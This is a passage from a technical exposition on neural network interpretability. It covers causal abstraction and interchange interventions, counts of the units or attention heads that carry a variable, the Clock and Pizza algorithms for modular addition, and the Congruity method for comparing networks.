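The general proof works similarly. There are uncountably many real numbers, so a map can make each coordinate identify the whole input on its own. A mixed state then identifies the inputs it came from, and the map can send it to activations that produce the required answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

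### From the theorem to trained maps

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: ones that leave the units unchanged, rotations, and invertible neural networks, which are nonlinear. In one task, an MLP received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether both pairs or neither contained matching objects. Rotations aligned the expected algorithm well with the first layers of the trained MLP but much worse with the third. With the nonlinear maps, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. The most complex maps also achieved an IIA above 80% in an untrained MLP with random weights.

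They also tested Pythia, a family of language models. Each prompt introduces two people and has one of them give something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm's single variable records the order in which the names appear. Only the versions with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect at random initialisation.

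Random models cannot do the task, so most of the computation must happen in the map. This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The maps also scored well on held-out prompts, so they had not merely memorised particular pairs. But when the training and test prompts used different names, IIA on the test prompts was low.

### Replies

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the false match in COUNTING with the extra copies. After a linear swap in a single hidden layer, the output before thresholding is the sum of a term that depends on the base and a term that depends on the donor. Changing to a donor with v = 1 therefore shifts the output by the same amount on every base. The algorithm requires this change to raise the answer from 0 to 1 when x3 is 0 and lower it from 1 to 0 when x3 is 1, so no linear map can match it.

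The linear restriction can miss variables, since networks may store some of them nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that repeat sequences and store each symbol's position in the magnitude of a vector, with several layers nested like an onion. But they knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Whether the restriction is reasonable therefore depends on the kind of network.

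Linear maps can also create false matches. Suppose one hidden unit copies x1 but has an outgoing weight of zero, while another is always 0 but has an outgoing weight of 2. If x1 is 0 on the base and 1 on the donor, swapping the activations along the diagonal direction between these two units sets both to ½ and raises the output by 1. The output rises because the swap activates a unit that is 0 on every real input, but the result wrongly suggests that the network uses its copy of x1. Sutter and colleagues recount a dispute about such cases, in which Makelov and colleagues call them interpretability illusions and Wu and colleagues reply that they may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method.

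Another option is to report how accuracy varies with the complexity of the map. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect alignment throughout training, so its score is weak evidence of what the model learned. Simpler maps succeeded only later in training, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This pattern is informative, and comparing it with a random network serves the same purpose as it does for probes. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for how much complexity to allow. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that the maps had also partly learned the task.

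Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that every such match is a good explanation, as they do with other contrived translations. They want an explanation to predict what the system will do on new inputs, after further training, or on loosely defined tasks whose examples nobody can list in full. The failure on new names fits this argument, since those maps worked only for the names in their training data.

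This reply is hardest to apply to Boolean tasks. A complete truth table leaves no new bit strings to predict, and Geiger and colleagues concede that for a single, precisely defined behaviour it is hard to ask for more than a causal match. Further evidence has to come from outside the table, such as from fractional inputs, longer strings or additional training. Alternatively, researchers can withhold rows from the start, both when training the network and when fitting the map.

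Méloux and colleagues consider stricter validity criteria and combinations of several criteria. They also raise the possibility that uniqueness is unnecessary if the goal is only to predict and control a network. But an explanation that predicts a network's answers may not be enough to control it, and accepting several explanations is safe only for the interventions on which they agree. In the four-unit XOR network, "it compares the bits" and "it counts the 1s" both predict every answer, yet an engineer who believed only the comparing explanation, and altered only p and q, would get the wrong result on a quarter of the pairs.

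### Claims that two networks differ

Suppose one team reports that its XOR network compares the input bits, and another reports that its network counts them. Both teams could be describing the four-unit network. Different valid explanations for two networks are therefore weak evidence that the networks work differently, because each explanation may also be valid for the other network.

Showing that an explanation fits one network and cannot fit the other is stronger evidence. CHAIN passes the test for x1 XOR x2, while LOOKUP and COUNTING fail it under every possible map of their hidden layers. Researchers have to search both networks in the same way, because if they tried only whole units in one and rotations in the other, the search could cause the difference in results.

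Failing to find an alignment also doesn't rule out an algorithm. In the task with two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues tried to align an algorithm that copies the first object, and all three kinds of map stayed near 50%. Further experiments suggested that the hidden layers did contain the object's identity but the nonlinear maps were too small to use it. For LOOKUP and COUNTING, by contrast, we can prove that the necessary information is missing.

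Finding a shared explanation has the opposite weakness. Any two networks that solve the task share the trivial algorithm, and with unrestricted maps they may share every other algorithm too. For example, adding the three unused copies in COUNTING changes neither the network's answers nor the units that produce them, but it turns x1 XOR x2 from an impossible match into a perfect one. Under linear maps, the algorithm fails with or without the copies, as we would want from a test that ignores unused units.

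The same cautions apply to the MLPs that Li and colleagues compared with the SBC. Finding a subnetwork of logic gates in one of them would show that a Boolean circuit is among its valid explanations, but the MLP might also compute the answer by counting. Showing that it does not run the SBC's circuit would require testing that circuit's variables under a stated class of maps, which is much more demanding than counting two-valued units. Sun and Toneva instead ask whether two models share an interpretation, without first having to say what that interpretation is.

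## Equally accurate trained networks compared from the inside

People designed LOOKUP, COUNTING and CHAIN to differ. To find out whether training also produces different algorithms for the same task, researchers have to train many networks, keep those that score equally well, and compare their hidden units.

### How many units carry the parity

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal workings of 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates the same hidden units after each item. These networks read six bits and, after each bit, output the parity of the bits so far. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

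To do this, a network must carry some information from each bit to the next, and the parity so far is enough. He and colleagues used interchange interventions to find out how many units carry this parity. They run the network on a three-bit base prefix and, separately, on a three-bit donor prefix. They then replace the values of some units in the base run with those from the donor run, and the network reads a three-bit suffix. The swap succeeds if the output is the parity of the donor prefix and the suffix together. For example, with base 100, donor 110 and suffix 010, a successful swap changes the output from 0 to 1.

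There are only 512 combinations of base, donor and suffix, and 64 sets of units, so the team could compute the success rate of every set exactly. As in the three-bit example, swapping no units succeeds half the time. The smallest set with a success rate above 0.9 had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They ran a similar test on GPT-2 small and on five models with the same architecture, which another group had trained with one recipe but different random seeds. As in Sutter and colleagues' test of Pythia, each prompt names two people, and the model has to predict which of them receives something. If the prompt repeats John's name as the giver, the answer is Mary. The donor prompt repeats Mary's name instead, so the answer is John. The swaps replaced the outputs of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Each model has 144 heads.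 All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate.

| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Best four | Heads needed at 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 0.982 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 2 | 2 |
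| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 2 | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the five models that differ only in their seed all need two heads. GPT-2 small needs three, but OpenAI trained it separately, so the seed may not explain the difference. At 0.95, the five models no longer all need the same number of heads. The counts are sensitive to small changes in the threshold, since raising it from 0.9 to 0.91 would add a head to three of the six models.

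### The cost of establishing a count

When there are too many prompts to list, researchers have to estimate success rates from a sample. He and colleagues work out how many trials it takes to establish a claim such as "some set of at most three units succeeds more than 90% of the time". If the probability of asserting a false claim must be at most α, the average number of trials is at least

log(1/α) / D*

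where log is the natural logarithm. D* is the information distance, which measures how much evidence an average trial provides against the closest alternative in which the claim is false. Here that alternative is a best set that succeeds exactly 90% of the time. If the best set's true success rate is μ and the threshold is τ, then

D* = μ log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

Suppose μ is 0.94 and τ is 0.9. Then D* is 0.94 × 0.0435 − 0.06 × 0.5108, or about 0.01023. For α = 0.05, log(1/α) is 2.996, so the claim requires at least 2.996/0.01023, or about 293 trials. In one of the recurrent networks with these values, the team's test needed a median of about 1,280 trials, partly because the best set was not known in advance.

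The number of trials needed rises quickly as the success rate approaches the threshold. The minimum is about 1,260 trials when the best set has a success rate of 0.92 and about 5,230 when it has a rate of 0.91, so halving the gap to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials. The claim that three heads are enough in GPT-2 small rests on a success rate of 0.905 and required about 94,000 trials, while the claim that two are enough for seed 81 required 391.

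If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. This happens when a tester uses only a truth table to decide whether a network is LOOKUP or COUNTING, because both give the same answer in every trial.

An estimate from few prompts can produce a wrong count. He and colleagues simulated researchers who test every set on 100 prompts and accept any set whose observed rate exceeds the threshold. When the best set's true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, these researchers accepted a set 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they did so 16% of the time. Two teams could therefore report different counts for the same network.

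An exact count of the heads a model needs also requires proof that no smaller set works. In larger language models, ruling out all single heads took roughly 1,000 trials, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. The team found exact counts for three Qwen2.5 models that name countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 billion and 3 billion each need exactly three.

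### More units or a different algorithm?

He and colleagues conclude that equally accurate networks "implement different circuits", by which they mean different sets of units or heads. Redundancy could produce the same counts even if the networks used one algorithm.

A recurrent network could store the parity so far in several hidden units. At each step it would average these copies, round the average to 0 or 1 (with ½ rounding up), XOR the rounded value with the next bit, and write the result to every copy. If we swap half the copies, the average is ½ whenever the base and donor disagree, and the swap succeeds 75% of the time overall. Swapping one more copy raises this to 100%. With two, four and six copies, the smallest sufficient sets therefore have two, three and four units. He and colleagues found the same sizes, but these three hypothetical networks all run the same algorithm.

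Two networks with equal counts can also run different algorithms. One could use a single unit to store the parity so far, and the other could use a single unit to store the number of 1s so far, then check at the end whether it is odd. Swapping that unit succeeds every time in both networks.

Four exact copies with equal influence would be interchangeable, so any three would be sufficient. In each language model, however, the smallest sufficient set was unique among the 14 heads that He and colleagues examined most closely. Copies with unequal influence could also explain this. If four copies have weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 in the average, the two heavier ones are the only pair that succeeds more than 90% of the time.

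Other details make redundancy more plausible. In all five seed models, the sufficient pair consists of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. The heads' indices within their layers differ between models, but these are as arbitrary as the order of hidden units. In one model, the count at the 0.95 threshold went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%. The simpler explanation is that the success rate drifted across the threshold, not that the model dropped one algorithm and later returned to it. Sun and Toneva also cite earlier work on the same sentence task, in which larger Pythia models needed more components although their interpretation stayed the same.

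These experiments show that equally accurate networks differ in how many units carry a variable. They are weak evidence that the networks' algorithms differ, because nobody has worked out what the 30 recurrent networks compute at each step.

### Clock and Pizza

Researchers know much more about networks trained on modular addition, which divides a sum by a fixed number and keeps only the remainder. On a clock face, 10 + 3 = 1 because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. XOR is addition modulo 2.

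In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on addition modulo 59. The networks trained on 80% of the 3,481 input pairs. The team kept only the networks that got all the other pairs right, and found two algorithms among them.

Both algorithms begin by placing each number on a circle, at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

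for some whole number k, called the frequency. An ordinary clock face has twelve numbers and k = 1, so each step is 30°.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. It uses the identities

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

and gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum. For 10 + 3, the angles 300° and 90° add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1.

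The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. For 7 and 6, which also sum to 1, it lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices. Doubling the angle turns both 15° and 195° into 30°, which gives the answer 1.

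A ReLU network can double the angle approximately by using absolute values. If the midpoint is at angle t and distance r from the centre, its coordinates are r cos t and r sin t, and

|r cos t| − |r sin t| ≈ r cos 2t

Two ReLU units are enough for an absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The score for c is then approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. On a twelve-hour clock face, the correct answers get these scores:

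| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, just as it is for 9 + 3. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs are close to it. Trained networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

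The Clock multiplies numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only sums and absolute values, so an MLP can run it. For XOR, if +1 stands for 0 and −1 for 1, the Clock's method multiplies the two signs. The Pizza's method averages them and takes the absolute value, which is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 if they differ.

### Telling the two apart

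Zhong and colleagues used two measures to classify networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how a candidate answer's score responds to small changes in the point for a and in the point for b. It is the cosine of the angle between the score's gradients with respect to the two points. The Pizza algorithm starts by adding the points, so the two gradients are identical and the measure is 1. For an ideal Clock with one circle, the cosine is cos w(a − b), which averages to 0 over all pairs. The team's example Pizza network scored 0.994, and its example Clock network scored 0.334.

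The other measure, distance irrelevance, looks at how the correct answer's score varies. The researcher groups the input pairs by their difference a − b and computes

(average standard deviation within a group) / (standard deviation over all pairs)

In an ideal Pizza with one circle, all pairs in a group have the same score, so the measure is 0. The measure was 0.17 for the example Pizza network and 0.85 for the example Clock network. But an ideal Clock gives every correct answer the same score, so the measure would be 0/0, which is undefined. The measure is high for real Clocks because their scores vary for other reasons, and Zhong and colleagues were surprised that the scores depended on a + b. A high value is therefore good evidence against the Pizza algorithm but weaker evidence for the Clock.

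After isolating one circle in the Pizza network, they also found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The Clock formula also fits fairly well because the two formulas overlap. The average of |cos x| is 2/π and the average of its square is 1/2, so the Clock formula can explain (2/π)²/(1/2), or 81%, of the variance in an ideal Pizza network's scores. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds the same 0.81 on synthetic examples and warns that explained variance alone cannot distinguish the two algorithms. The paper's networks, trained with several learning rules, had distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for every rule and seed, so different training runs can give similar results.

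To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to use the Pizza, while those with mostly ordinary attention tended to use the Clock, and the transition was fairly sharp. In wider networks, the transition to the Clock came at a higher share of ordinary attention. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others. After several tries, the team also found a wide network with ordinary attention that used the Pizza.

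The two algorithms do not cover all the networks the team trained. The embeddings (the learned vectors for the input numbers) formed clean circles in only 34% of the one-layer networks and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In the rest, they formed lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clocks, Pizzas and ordinary MLPs all run the same abstract algorithm, called the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

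The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets. This doesn't work directly for 59 because 59 is prime and can't be split into smaller factors.

The trained networks instead use sets of numbers that are close together on one of their circles. Zhong and colleagues' example Pizza network had circles with frequencies 17 and 3, among others. On the first circle, the neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17, because 7 × 17 = 119, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. On the second, its neighbours are 49 and 30, because 20 × 3 = 60, which also leaves 1. If the correct answer is 10, the units for the first circle also give some support to 3 and 17, and those for the second give some to 49 and 30.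 When the output layer adds up the support from all the circles, 10 has the largest total.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In their model of the output, four random frequencies for modulus 59, or eight for modulus 5,900, are enough to give at least an even chance that the correct answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of the highest possible score. The trained networks followed this logarithmic pattern. The team also replaced first-layer units with fitted sine waves without lowering accuracy, across many architectures and training settings.

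One-layer MLPs with a separate input for every possible number don't fit the pattern, because they use about n/2 frequencies for modulus n. Adding a layer or learned embeddings reduces this to a handful, and the team does not know why.

McCracken and colleagues accept that Clocks and Pizzas differ in their details, and compare them to two programs for breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph, that store their data differently. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, arguing that the networks labelled Clock and Pizza also have practically the same internal representations.

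Their argument starts from the sum that a typical first-layer unit computes before its ReLU:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Here φ and ψ are constants that the unit learned. If φ = ψ, the sum equals

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. So if φ = ψ in every unit with a given frequency, those two numbers determine all the units' activations, which lie on a flat disc. If φ and ψ vary independently, the activations depend on four numbers (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb) and lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the circle that the Clock algorithm predicts.

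Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the original Clock and Pizza examples and found the same disc in both. They then trained 703 networks of each of four kinds. φ and ψ were usually close in networks with ordinary attention, networks with constant attention, and MLPs that add the two embeddings. MLPs that concatenate the embeddings had a torus.

This is good evidence that the networks labelled as Clocks do not work as the Clock formulas describe. But the two kinds of transformer do differ. When the team recomputed Zhong and colleagues' measures, the values for individual networks of the two kinds overlapped, but the distributions differed clearly, especially for gradient symmetricity. In the networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer units also had a component that depended on the sum a + b, as the Clock algorithm would require.

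The team treats the torus as part of the same universal solution because a linear projection turns it into the disc. However, the projection loses information. Both inputs are available separately on the torus, but 3 + 10 and 10 + 3 produce identical activations on the disc, so no probe or intervention there can recover which number came first. The side-by-side MLP is therefore different by the criterion that separated the parity networks, which was whether they shared intermediate variables.

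The verdict changes with the level of description:

| What we compare | Ordinary and constant attention | Added and side-by-side embeddings in MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | same | same |
| Combining evidence from several frequencies | same | same |
| Shape of first-layer activations | nearly the same | different |
| Zhong and colleagues' two measures | different on average, with overlap | clearly different |

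Readers may need only the second row to understand why these networks get unfamiliar sums right, but they need the third row to change the first input by editing activations.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

The dispute about Clocks and Pizzas arose because researchers first described each algorithm and then argued about whether the descriptions matched. Sun and Toneva try to avoid describing the algorithms. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If two networks share an interpretation, it should be possible to make one look like the other by changing the parts of it that don't matter.

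Their procedure, Congruity, repeats these steps:

1. Make two variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its answers.
2. Measure how well a linear map can predict one variant's activations from another's, in both directions.
3. Check whether a variant of the first network is at least as close to its sibling as to a variant of the second network. Do the same starting from the second network.

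If the networks share an interpretation, siblings should win about half of these comparisons. If they don't, siblings should nearly always win. With n rounds there are 2n comparisons, and if siblings win s of them, the score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

Ten wins in ten rounds give a score of 1, thirteen give 0.7, and twenty give 0.

The blend of LOOKUP and COUNTING shows why the variants are needed. Its hidden activations are the same at t = 0 and t = 1, so comparing them directly would find no difference. Congruity would scramble the units each version does not use, so mainly the units it does use would still match between siblings.

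This works only if researchers correctly identify the components that don't matter. Sun and Toneva test components one at a time, which is fast but can be misleading when components have copies, as with the tripled LOOKUP units. Researchers should therefore check that every variant still solves the task.

Congruity worked well on the permutation task, where Sun and Toneva knew which of six procedures each network followed. Networks that used the same procedure had high scores. Pairs that used different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs that combined a sorting and a counting procedure averaged 0.01, so the score also reflected that two ways of sorting have more in common than sorting and counting do.

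Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on completing sentences about Mary and John. Earlier work had found that models within each family solve this task the same way, but that the two families solve it differently. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

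Middling scores are hard to interpret. Another experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it labels words by part of speech, and the score was 0.48. That is higher than the average score between two sorting procedures, even though predicting text and labelling words are different tasks. Both tasks used the same GPT-2 model, which may have made the activations more alike.

Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate similar activations to shared interpretations. Leaving out several error terms, the upper bound is

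distance between interpretations ≤ spread of the first + spread of the second + distance between activations

An interpretation's spread is the largest difference between two networks that implement it. If two interpretations each have a spread of 0.4 and the networks' activations differ by only 0.1, the interpretations could still be 0.9 apart. Similar activations are therefore strong evidence that the interpretations are similar only when the spreads are small.

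One of the omitted error terms is small only if a linear map can approximately predict the output from each layer's activations and another can predict the activations from the output. This may be reasonable for a language model, whose output is a long list of scores. But on a Boolean task with a single-bit output, the output can predict a layer's activations only if they take roughly two patterns, one for each answer. LOOKUP's hidden layer has five patterns, COUNTING's has four, and CHAIN's first layer has six, so the bounds provide little information about the parity networks. Congruity may still work on Boolean tasks without a useful guarantee, since it separated the procedures on the permutation task, which also has a yes-or-no answer.
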